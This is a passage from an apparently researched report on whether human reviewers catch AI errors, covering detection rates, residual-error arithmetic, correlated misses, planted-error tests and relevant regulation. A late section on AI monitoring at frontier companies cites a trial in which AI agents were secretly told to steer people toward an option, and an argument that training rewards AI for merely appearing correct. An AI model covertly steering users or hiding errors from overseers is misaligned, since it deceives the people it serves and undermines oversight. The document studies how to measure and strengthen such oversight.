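Participants who had to do the extra work were 68% accurate overall, against 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have raised participants' threshold for rejecting a value without making them worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones. Whether a higher threshold is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bank that considers a missed launderer worse than a few wasted investigations would want a lower threshold.

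The researchers recommend, but did not test, having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error never creates work for the person who flags it. AML teams already have a similar split, since an analyst who escalates an alert passes the investigation to someone else. But the analyst still has a reason to close alerts if escalating one requires a page of writing and closing one requires only a sentence.

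Keeping a permanent record of AI results may also discourage radiologists from disagreeing with them. When Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI results would not stay on file, unnecessary follow-up scans after wrong "abnormal" results fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two of 40 readings. Misses fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, which could be due to chance.

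Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its result is on record. Two of the Munich radiologists gave the same reason for ordering scans they thought unnecessary. The effect could be larger in a real hospital, where a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit. A hospital could delete AI results to avoid this, but that would destroy the evidence needed to investigate an error or to measure how often radiologists catch one. It could instead keep the results and promise to support radiologists who record a reason for disagreeing, though nobody appears to have tested whether that works.

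### Remedies tested on professionals

The table judges each remedy by its effect on both rates. "Unclear" means that the experiment did not settle the question.

| Remedy | Caught more wrong outputs? | Rejected more correct outputs? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the suspicious area | Yes, but possibly through practice | No sign of it | Five radiologists |
| Heatmap | Yes, but possibly through practice | No sign of it | Six radiologists |
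| AI result not kept on file | Slightly | Unclear | Five radiologists |
| Reading before seeing the AI output | Little sign of it | Possibly | Six radiologists in one experiment, eight in another |
| Explanations | No | No sign of it | Three fraud analysts; mostly students in intensive care |
| No need to type the correct value | Yes | Yes | Crowdworkers |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | No | Crowdworkers |

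Only the box and the heatmap seem to have raised detection without causing more false alarms, and both still need a trial that rules out practice as the cause. Radiologists have taken part in these tests, but no published trial appears to have tested any remedy on AML analysts or contract lawyers checking AI output. The three fraud analysts are the closest substitute for AML analysts.

A bank could test a remedy by adding prepared alerts to its ordinary work, as in the design for 40 analysts described earlier, and giving the remedy to a random half of them. Each group of 20 would make 200 judgments of wrong recommendations, ten from each analyst and five on each case. With the same correlations of 0.1 as before:

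design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.3

effective sample per group = 200 / 2.3 = 87

If the detection rate were about 40%, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 15 percentage points either way. A remedy that raised the rate from 40% to 50% would be well worth having, but the bank probably couldn't distinguish its effect from chance. Four or five banks of that size would have to pool their results to have a good chance of doing so.

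## How much error remains after human review

If a bank found that its analysts catch 40% of wrong AI recommendations, it still wouldn't know whether its final decisions are better than the AI's own. That also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the analysts reject correct recommendations.

### The residual error rate

The residual error rate, R, is the share of final decisions that are still wrong after review. It adds the AI errors that survive to the errors that the reviewer introduces:

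R = e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)f

Here, e is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a detected error, and f is the chance that the reviewer makes a correct output wrong. The product dc is the correction rate. When only two answers are possible, c is 1, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. The value of f can be lower than the false alarm rate, because a reviewer may doubt a correct output, look again and keep it.

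Suppose c is 1, d is 40% and f is 1%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | AI errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 395 (3.95%) |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 (1.59%) |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows. Review removes about a fifth of the errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but increases them by more than half when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

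Few experiments report all four quantities. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports them for AI reviewers. One model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model then revised the rejected ones.

| Reviewer | d | c | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 48% |
| The same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 9 of 41 (22%) | 3 of 52 (6%) | 42% |
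| A model from another developer | 27 of 48 (56%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 0 of 52 | 36% |

The reviewer with the higher detection rate left more wrong answers (42% versus 36%), although the difference could be due to chance. The same-model reviewer also rejected 18 right answers. Only three of them ended up wrong, because the first model kept its original answer in the other 15 cases. A person who has to obey a reviewer could not do that.

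### Break-even and harm

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer puts right more outputs than they spoil:

e·d·c > (1 − e)f

With a detection rate of 40% and the same c and f as before, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. If a hospital buys a more accurate tool and keeps the same reviewers, they could therefore start to add more errors than they remove.

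In practice, reviewers would probably demand stronger evidence as errors became rarer, which would lower both d and f. But even the ideal threshold may not help much. If a reviewer has a d′ of 1.67, as in the earlier signal detection example, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the model implies that the reviewer would do best by rejecting only the most blatant 3% or so of errors. This would reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.99%.

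Counting errors equally can give the wrong verdict, however. Weighted by harm, the condition becomes:

e·d·c × (average harm of an error put right) > (1 − e)f × (average harm of an error added)

At the invented bank described earlier, the AI recommends closing 9,000 alerts, 50 of them suspicious. The analysts catch 20 of the 50 and wrongly escalate about 450 innocent alerts. Their review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 480, but it still reduces harm if missing a suspicious alert is more than about 22 times as harmful as a needless escalation. Most banks would probably judge a missed alert to be at least that much worse, since a needless escalation takes some of an investigator's time and annoys a customer.

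Weighting errors by severity can also make review look worse. In the 5% example, the reviewer corrects 200 wrong outputs and makes 95 correct ones wrong. If the 200 errors were mostly awkward phrases in discharge notes and the 95 included wrong doses, review would do more harm than good.

### Four alternatives to compare

Whether a detection rate is high enough to make human review worthwhile depends on what the organisation would do instead. It could use the AI alone, a person alone, two people, or the AI with a second automated check.

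People who review an AI's output often make fewer errors than people working alone, but more than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, describes this as the usual pattern when the AI is more accurate than the person. The law students who checked default judgments were an exception, since their error rate with the AI's help was slightly lower than the AI's own.

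In breast screening programmes that use two radiologists per image, one radiologist working with AI has to be compared with two radiologists, which is a higher standard than one alone. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, final decisions were less accurate when AI replaced the first radiologist. This comparison is of little use to a hospital with only one radiologist per image.

Automated checks are becoming a serious alternative to human review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them for about $0.30 per paper. It also made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 injected mistakes. Researchers also checked the 316 mistakes it reported in a separate set of papers and confirmed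 263 of them (83%).

These results do not apply to scans, alerts or contracts, and AI judges are poor at noticing omissions in clinical notes. Still, an organisation that pays a professional to catch 40% of errors should find out what a second program would catch in the same test.

### Why miss rates rarely multiply

An organisation could also use both a human reviewer and an automated check. If the person misses 60% of errors and the check misses 40%, the share that gets past both will be 24% (60% × 40%) only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss an error that the check missed than any other error.

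Suppose instead that half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Automated check misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both miss | 3% | 63% | 33% |

The person and the program do not influence each other here, but 33% of errors get past both because both tend to miss subtle ones. In the worst case, the person misses every error the program misses, and the joint miss rate is 40%, the same as for the program alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns of this when an AI reviews code written by a similar AI.

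Litvak's results show that multiplying miss rates can greatly underestimate how many errors remain. Seven of the 100 errors, all omissions, escaped all 11 systems he lists. If the systems had made independent mistakes, fewer than one in 6,000 would have. Full independence was unlikely because some of the systems were versions of the same model, but pooling them still helped, since the best single system missed 29.

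A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so this problem may grow.

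Models seem more likely than people to make the same errors as one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI forecasters, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. This is a reason to add a second person rather than a second model, at least in forecasting.

A human reviewer and an AI can also miss the same things. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Training may increase this overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards AI for appearing correct to human judges, so the remaining errors may be the ones people are least likely to notice.

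The AI may also change how the person works. On the cancers that the tool in Nottingham had missed, the typical reader's miss rate roughly doubled with AI, though the order of the sessions may explain part of the increase. Multiplying the tool's miss rate by the radiologists' unaided miss rate would have predicted that both would miss about half as many cancers as they actually did. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes testing the clinician and the AI on the same cases and counting the errors they share.

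### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

Radiologists make a similar mistake about independence when they combine an AI prediction with their own reading. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

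The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions, but on average came no closer to the specialists' opinion. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' estimates by 4%.

The lack of an average gain conceals benefits and harms that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

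log odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log odds without AI)

Someone who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would give each a weight of 1, but would count only what the prediction added to their reading. The radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of that weight. In the model that best matched their answers, they also treated the AI's prediction as entirely separate evidence from their own reading.

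In this model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but cannot make a radiologist less accurate, because every adjustment is still in the right direction. Treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own can reverse the direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 60%, and the AI says 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% average, a radiologist who considers it separately will raise their estimate. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when an image looks this suspicious, the radiologist should lower their estimate. The real radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

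Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, based on the AI's prediction. They compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, and chose the option with the lowest combined cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time, valuing that time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed abnormality cost less than $100. If a missed abnormality cost much more, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

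These calculations also needed a weight for how harmful each type of error is. The radiologists' own follow-up decisions implied that a false negative was about twice as bad as a false positive. At that weight, the reviewer in the 1% example above would still do more harm than good, even if every AI error were a false negative and every error the reviewer added were a false positive. To break even in that case, a false negative would have to be about 2.5 times as bad as a false positive.

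The finding of no average gain is strong for this tool, because it comes from a large group of professionals and held up under several changes to the scoring. The case for dividing up the work is weaker, because it is based on one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The researchers also leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. Agarwal and colleagues released earlier versions in the NBER working paper series, which is not peer reviewed.

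### Responsibility and redress

Some people would object to letting the AI decide alone even if it made fewer mistakes. In-Mind calls removing people from decisions "often ethically unacceptable", and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* lists taking responsibility for the decision as one of a human reviewer's contributions. A person who is refused a benefit may reasonably want an official who can hear their objection, explain the refusal and change it.

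This argument does not depend on the reviewer catching errors, so a low detection rate does not refute it. It also does not support the claim that review makes decisions more accurate. An organisation that keeps a reviewer for the sake of responsibility should say so and measure how many extra wrong decisions result. In the 1% example, review adds 59 wrong decisions in every 10,000.

Redress may not require a person to approve every output. An agency could let AI make routine decisions and have officials hear appeals, with time to read the whole file. This would work best when people know they have lost something. A patient whose cancer the AI missed has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear, and a launderer whose alert the AI closed will not complain. For such errors, an appeals process is a poor substitute for checking, and holding the person who signs responsible means little if they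 have no realistic way to find the mistake.

### The cost of checking

Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two figures for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said AI could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The accompanying paper puts the speedup from GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

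Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks:

break-even cost of an error = 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes

The tool is worth using only if a missed error costs less than ten hours to deal with.

He also models how long a person should check. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate is above:

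5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Above that level, a reviewer who minimises total time keeps checking until only 0.85% of outputs contain an error they have missed. They would therefore catch 83% of errors if the AI were wrong 5% of the time, 58% at 2% and 15% at 1%. So a low detection rate can be sensible when the AI is rarely wrong, provided the reviewer knows its true error rate.

Reviewers who think the AI is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not with people. When he told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when given the true rate. He also assumes in his model that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If they did so at any realistic rate, checking would stop being worthwhile at a higher AI error rate than in his model.

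Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much checking a tool needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to reach a reliability target of 76%.

### A benefits simulation with an assumed correction rate

Some policy models assume a correction rate because nobody has measured one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. That rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits, so errors are weighted by dollar amount, but underpaying a family by $100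 counts the same as overpaying it by $100.

In the simulation, an AI tool reads each case file and flags possible errors, and an experienced member of staff checks the flags before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags:

share of visible errors corrected = 80% × 80% = 64%

Staff also use a statistical risk score to decide which cases to check first, and search some unflagged cases themselves. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above the 6% threshold, this combination brings 26 below it. Using the risk score without AI flags brings 25 below it, but typically takes about seven times as much staff time.

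In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the combined approach works in 24 of 27 jurisdictions when humans correct 60% of flagged errors, and in all 27 when they correct 100%. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust within that range, but the simulation does not test lower rates. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages corrected only about a third of the wrong drafts. Their task was harder in one respect, because nobody had pointed out the possible errors, so benefits staff could well do better.

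The simulation also sets f to zero, which means a false flag wastes five minutes but never leads a member of staff to change a correct payment. One flag in five is false, so even occasional changes to correct payments would cancel some of the gains.

Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately and quickly staff resolve flags. States are unusually well placed to run them because auditors already reinvestigate a random sample of cases every month. A state could use the AI flags for a random half of its cases and compare the payment errors left in each half, without assuming a correction rate.

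## Tests of reviewers in live work and what the rules require

An employer can keep a detection rate up to date by planting errors in ordinary work throughout the year, as airports do with pictures of weapons. The employer must then make sure no planted error reaches a patient, a customer or a signed contract.

### How to plant errors in ordinary work

A planted item goes through four steps:

1. A small team outside the reviewers' department adds the item to the normal queue and enters it on a confidential list.
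2. The software records the reviewer's decision, any correction and any written doubt.
3. Once the decision is final, the software tells the reviewer that the item was a test and whether they caught the error.
4. The team withdraws the item and any report, letter or instruction that the reviewer produced from it.

It is safer for the software to hold back every finished item until it has checked the confidential list, so that the last step doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

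Testers can plant an invented case or alter the AI's output on a real one. If they forget to withdraw an old mammogram planted under a fictitious name, the hospital may send a letter to someone who doesn't exist, but forgetting to restore the AI's output for a real patient could cause a missed cancer. Invented cases are therefore the better default. Altering real ones makes sense only if the software can undo the change at once and the reviewer then looks at the case again.

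### Fictitious weapons on airport X-ray screens

Airports test screeners on real bags through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it, hoping to make screeners more diligent. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

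The best published results come from one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. The software added a threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned immediately whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the projection disappeared and the screener examined the bag again; otherwise, staff searched the bag.

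The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items, so projection scores are a useful measure. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of projected threats to catch 90% of real ones.

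Some projected threat images are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022) describes weapons that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed clothes. Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. A planted error in an AI summary could also stand out, for example because it is written in a different style or involves a customer with no history.

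The average score at the European airport rose over the four years and passed 90% in the later periods. The data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognise the stored pictures, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They also can't show whether high scorers were more perceptive or just more inclined to press the button. The system counted all rejected bags together, including those with oversized liquids, so there was no usable false alarm rate. A hospital or bank that copied the method would need to plant correct AI outputs as well as wrong ones.

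Projecting fake threats also makes threats more common, which is partly the purpose, since people tend to miss rare targets. The measured detection rate therefore applies only while the programme is running. If a hospital planted errors for three months and then stopped, its radiologists might catch a smaller share of errors afterwards.

The US programme shows how a live test can lapse without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses image projection. Local security directors check the scores monthly, and screeners who fall below a target have to take remedial training. But almost 14% of airports sent headquarters no results in fiscal year 2013. TSA explained that it had switched projection off for an extended period on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the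 software, and that older machines couldn't upload results automatically. It had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. A hospital that updates its AI tool could lose its test in the same way.

The results can help managers organise the work as well as judge the staff. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of projection data in which screeners began to miss more threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline then accelerated. A hospital could use planted errors to find out how long radiologists can check AI output before they need a break.

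### Undisclosed samples in clinical laboratories

US law requires most clinical laboratories to take part in proficiency testing. For most tests the rules cover, an approved outside programme sends the laboratory five samples three times a year without revealing the correct results. Under the federal regulations (42 CFR Part 493), the laboratory must process these samples alongside its patients' samples, using its regular staff and methods. It may not repeat a test more often than it would for a patient, or compare results with another laboratory before the deadline for reporting them.

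A laboratory must usually score at least 80% to pass. If it fails the same test twice in a row, or in two of three rounds, the regulator can order training or stop it from offering that test. A laboratory that deliberately sends its test samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate. The samples aren't linked to any patient, so no results have to be withdrawn afterwards.

The rules for cervical smears are closer to a test of someone checking AI, because they apply to each person who reads the slides. Once a year, each reader examines ten slides in two hours and must score at least 90%. The scoring takes harm into account, since someone who calls a cancer normal fails even if every other answer is right. An AI review test could use the same rule for the most serious errors.

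But in proficiency testing, laboratory staff know which samples are tests, even though they don't know the answers. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) compared these samples with ones that drug-testing laboratories believed came from real patients, and concluded that the laboratories took greater care with the samples they knew were tests. Proficiency testing is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can do than of what it does every day. An annual examination for radiologists who use AI would have the same limitation.

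### Seeded faults in software

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes two regular measurements for people who check software that AI has written, defended or tested. The first is how many seeded faults they catch without AI help, which shows whether they can still do the job. The second is their catch rate on seeded faults over time, which shows whether they are still checking. If only the second falls, the reviewers have kept their skill but become less vigilant. If both fall, reminders to pay attention are unlikely to help, and the reviewers probably need practice without AI.

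Ghanem also proposes a ratio that can show whether a reviewer shares the AI's blind spots:

ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

Suppose an audit later finds that a reviewer missed 45% of the AI's own errors but 30% of planted ones. The ratio of these miss rates is 1.5, so the planted errors overstated the reviewer's ability to catch real ones. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the planted errors were about as hard to catch as the real ones. It is difficult to find enough of the AI's own errors to calculate the ratio, particularly in a bank.

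Ghanem suggests keeping the test faults secret and changing them regularly. He also assumes that a reviewer who never overrides an AI known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. This is reasonable over thousands of outputs but unfair over a few. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 outputs. Ghanem's conceptual article includes no experiment, so it doesn't show that measuring these rates improves review.

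### Apollo Research's proposal for AI companies

AI companies increasingly use AI agents to do research and write code. Other AI systems monitor the agents, and people see only a small part of what these monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a test of whether this arrangement catches problems. Testers would place deliberate flaws in the agents' work and measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The companies would report the results to the US government, publish them in their safety reports, or both.

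Apollo has used seeded failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors escalate. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

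The proposed figure would be useful for judging the whole system but of little use for judging the people in it. In an invented example, testers seed 200 flaws, the monitors flag 160, automatic filters pass 40 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 30.

share that gets past everyone = (200 − 30) / 200 = 85%

human detection rate = 30 / 40 = 75%

The reviewers did fairly well on what they saw, but someone who read only the 85% figure would think they did very badly. A company would need to publish the count at each stage to show where the flaws were lost.

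Measuring the human review stage would also take time. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If testers planted five flaws a week among those 50, they would need 20 weeks to collect 100 judgments, and about one in ten of the transcripts people reviewed would be a test.

Apollo proposes a second test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. AI agents would submit some deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many of them people overrode. To show why this matters, Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour a particular option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure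 doesn't show how much influence the agent had.

### Objections to testing staff

Staff may feel that their employer is setting traps. To address this, employers usually tell staff that tests will happen but not when. The screeners at the European airport knew about the projections. In some countries, employers also need the agreement of staff representatives. A German works council, for example, has a legal say over technical equipment that monitors employees' performance.

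Trust also depends on how the scores are used. Some airports reward or punish screeners based on them, which is hard to defend unless each screener has seen enough images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. In the first six months, a screener needed to see 159 projected threats to reach that level. In the last six months, when most scores were high and close together, a screener needed 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

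A hospital would plant far fewer errors than that, so it should use the results to judge the review process and offer training, not to decide who keeps their job. Practice can also reduce anxiety. TSA screeners complained that a separate annual examination made them nervous enough to affect their performance. The agency split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on practical tasks. GAO reports that officials credited these changes with better pass rates. Pass rates may have risen because the test became easier, but staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted considered the changes an improvement.

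People who expect a test may check more carefully than usual, so a one-off test can overstate their normal performance. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own proposal. Continuous testing reduces the problem because the extra care becomes part of normal work. A bigger danger is that reviewers learn to look for tests instead of errors. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection. AI review software should therefore avoid telling a reviewer that a doubtful item "was not a test", because the reviewer could take this as confirmation that the AI was right.

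Covert tests with realistic material can provide a check on the planted errors, though GAO reports that TSA judged the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable.

The time lost varies greatly between jobs. At the pace of the breast-screening readers in Nottingham, 100 planted mammograms would take less than an hour a year. The test designed earlier for a bank's analysts would add about 2% to their workload. A lawyer might need an hour for a single contract, so ten planted contracts would take ten hours that the firm could not bill. Law firms could use short extracts instead, but these would not test whether the lawyer reads a long contract to the end.

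Employers may also worry that the records will end up in court. If a hospital has a document showing that its radiologists miss 40% of the AI's errors, the lawyer of a patient with a missed cancer will want to see it. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps much of the safety analysis that hospitals share with approved patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect medical records.

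The TSA has gone further and keeps its target score secret. That may be justified because a terrorist could use the information, but hospitals have no similar reason for secrecy. Federal law makes laboratories' proficiency results available to anyone who asks, and this hasn't stopped laboratories from operating. A sensible compromise is to publish the rate for the whole department and delete individual scores after a short period. Refusing to test has legal risks too, because a patient could argue that relying on an untested safeguard was careless.

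### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
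- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires anyone to measure a detection rate. A hospital could teach its radiologists about automation bias and give them an override button without finding out whether they catch the AI's errors. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a concrete check in its rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for them.

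Still, the Act arguably makes measurement hard to avoid. Article 9 requires a company to judge whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. If human review is one of those safeguards, the company needs some idea of how many errors the reviewers stop. But the Act does not specify what evidence is enough, and a regulator might accept training records and a description of the interface.

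*Human oversight of AI*, a commentary in the psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because there is little evidence that human oversight reduces risk. It also points out that the public is more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, whether or not that person improves the decisions. That is a good reason to require measurement of how well oversight works, since ineffective oversight may be worse than none if it persuades patients to trust a tool they would otherwise question.

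EU aviation law is more specific. Its implementing rules for airport security, in the version published by the Government of Gibraltar, include a section on the general principles of threat image projection and the composition of the images. The EU therefore already regulates planted tests for luggage screeners, but it has no equivalent for people who check AI readings of patients' X-rays.

### Which uses count as high-risk

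Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out most of the AI used in two of the three fields.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology software that helps with diagnosis | Usually yes | It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale |
| A bank's money-laundering detection | Generally no | The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include it |
| Contract review for a company or its lawyers | Generally no | The list covers tools for courts, not private legal work |

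Radiology software qualifies as high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU device law requires an independent body to assess most software that informs a diagnosis. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's annex, where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

For banks, the list includes tools that assess a person's creditworthiness but excludes tools that detect financial fraud. It doesn't mention monitoring for money laundering. A tool that monitored for money laundering and also assessed creditworthiness, using the same score to refuse loans, could still be high-risk.

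The legal entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. An assistant for checking default judgments, like the one tested on law students in Los Angeles, would probably be covered if a European court used it, but a contract-review tool in a law firm would not.

The testing software could itself be high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A bank that used AI to plant errors and grade its analysts might have to meet Article 14 for the test, even though the alert tool is exempt. A program that only counts right and wrong answers would probably not be AI under the Act.

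The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the list and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later date applies to radiology software.

### Rules for medical devices, banks and lawyers

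US device rules come closest to requiring a test of the reviewer. For software that marks suspicious regions on medical images, the Food and Drug Administration requires the manufacturer to show that the software improves readers' performance, usually by having radiologists read the same images with and without it. But the result is an average over all cases, which can improve even if radiologists accept most of the software's mistakes. A manufacturer could separately report results for the cases the software got wrong, often without collecting new data.

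US mammography clinics must also compare radiologists' positive findings with later biopsy results and analyse each radiologist's outcomes at least once a year. The rule does not require clinics to record what the AI suggested. If they recorded it, they could begin to use the same audit to measure how often each radiologist followed a false mark from the AI. The audit would be less useful for cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed, because it mainly follows up women with positive mammograms.

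Banks must test their controls in several ways, but the required tests rarely cover the analyst's judgment. US law requires an independent audit of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. New York's rules for banks (Part 504) require end-to-end testing of transaction monitoring and written procedures for how staff investigate alerts and document their decisions. A bank could satisfy the documentation rule with a comment on every closed alert, even if many comments only repeated the AI's summary. Supervisors' tests of sanctions screening, described earlier, also focus on the software.

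A new EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, requires "meaningful human intervention" when AI contributes to certain decisions about customers, such as refusing a customer or changing how closely the bank checks one. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which seems to require more than a signature. But closing an alert is not clearly one of these decisions, so the rule may not cover wrongly closed alerts, the AI error that worries banks most.

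Lawyers have to verify AI output as part of their duty of competence. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is influential but not binding, the American Bar Association says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In its contract-review example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger set.

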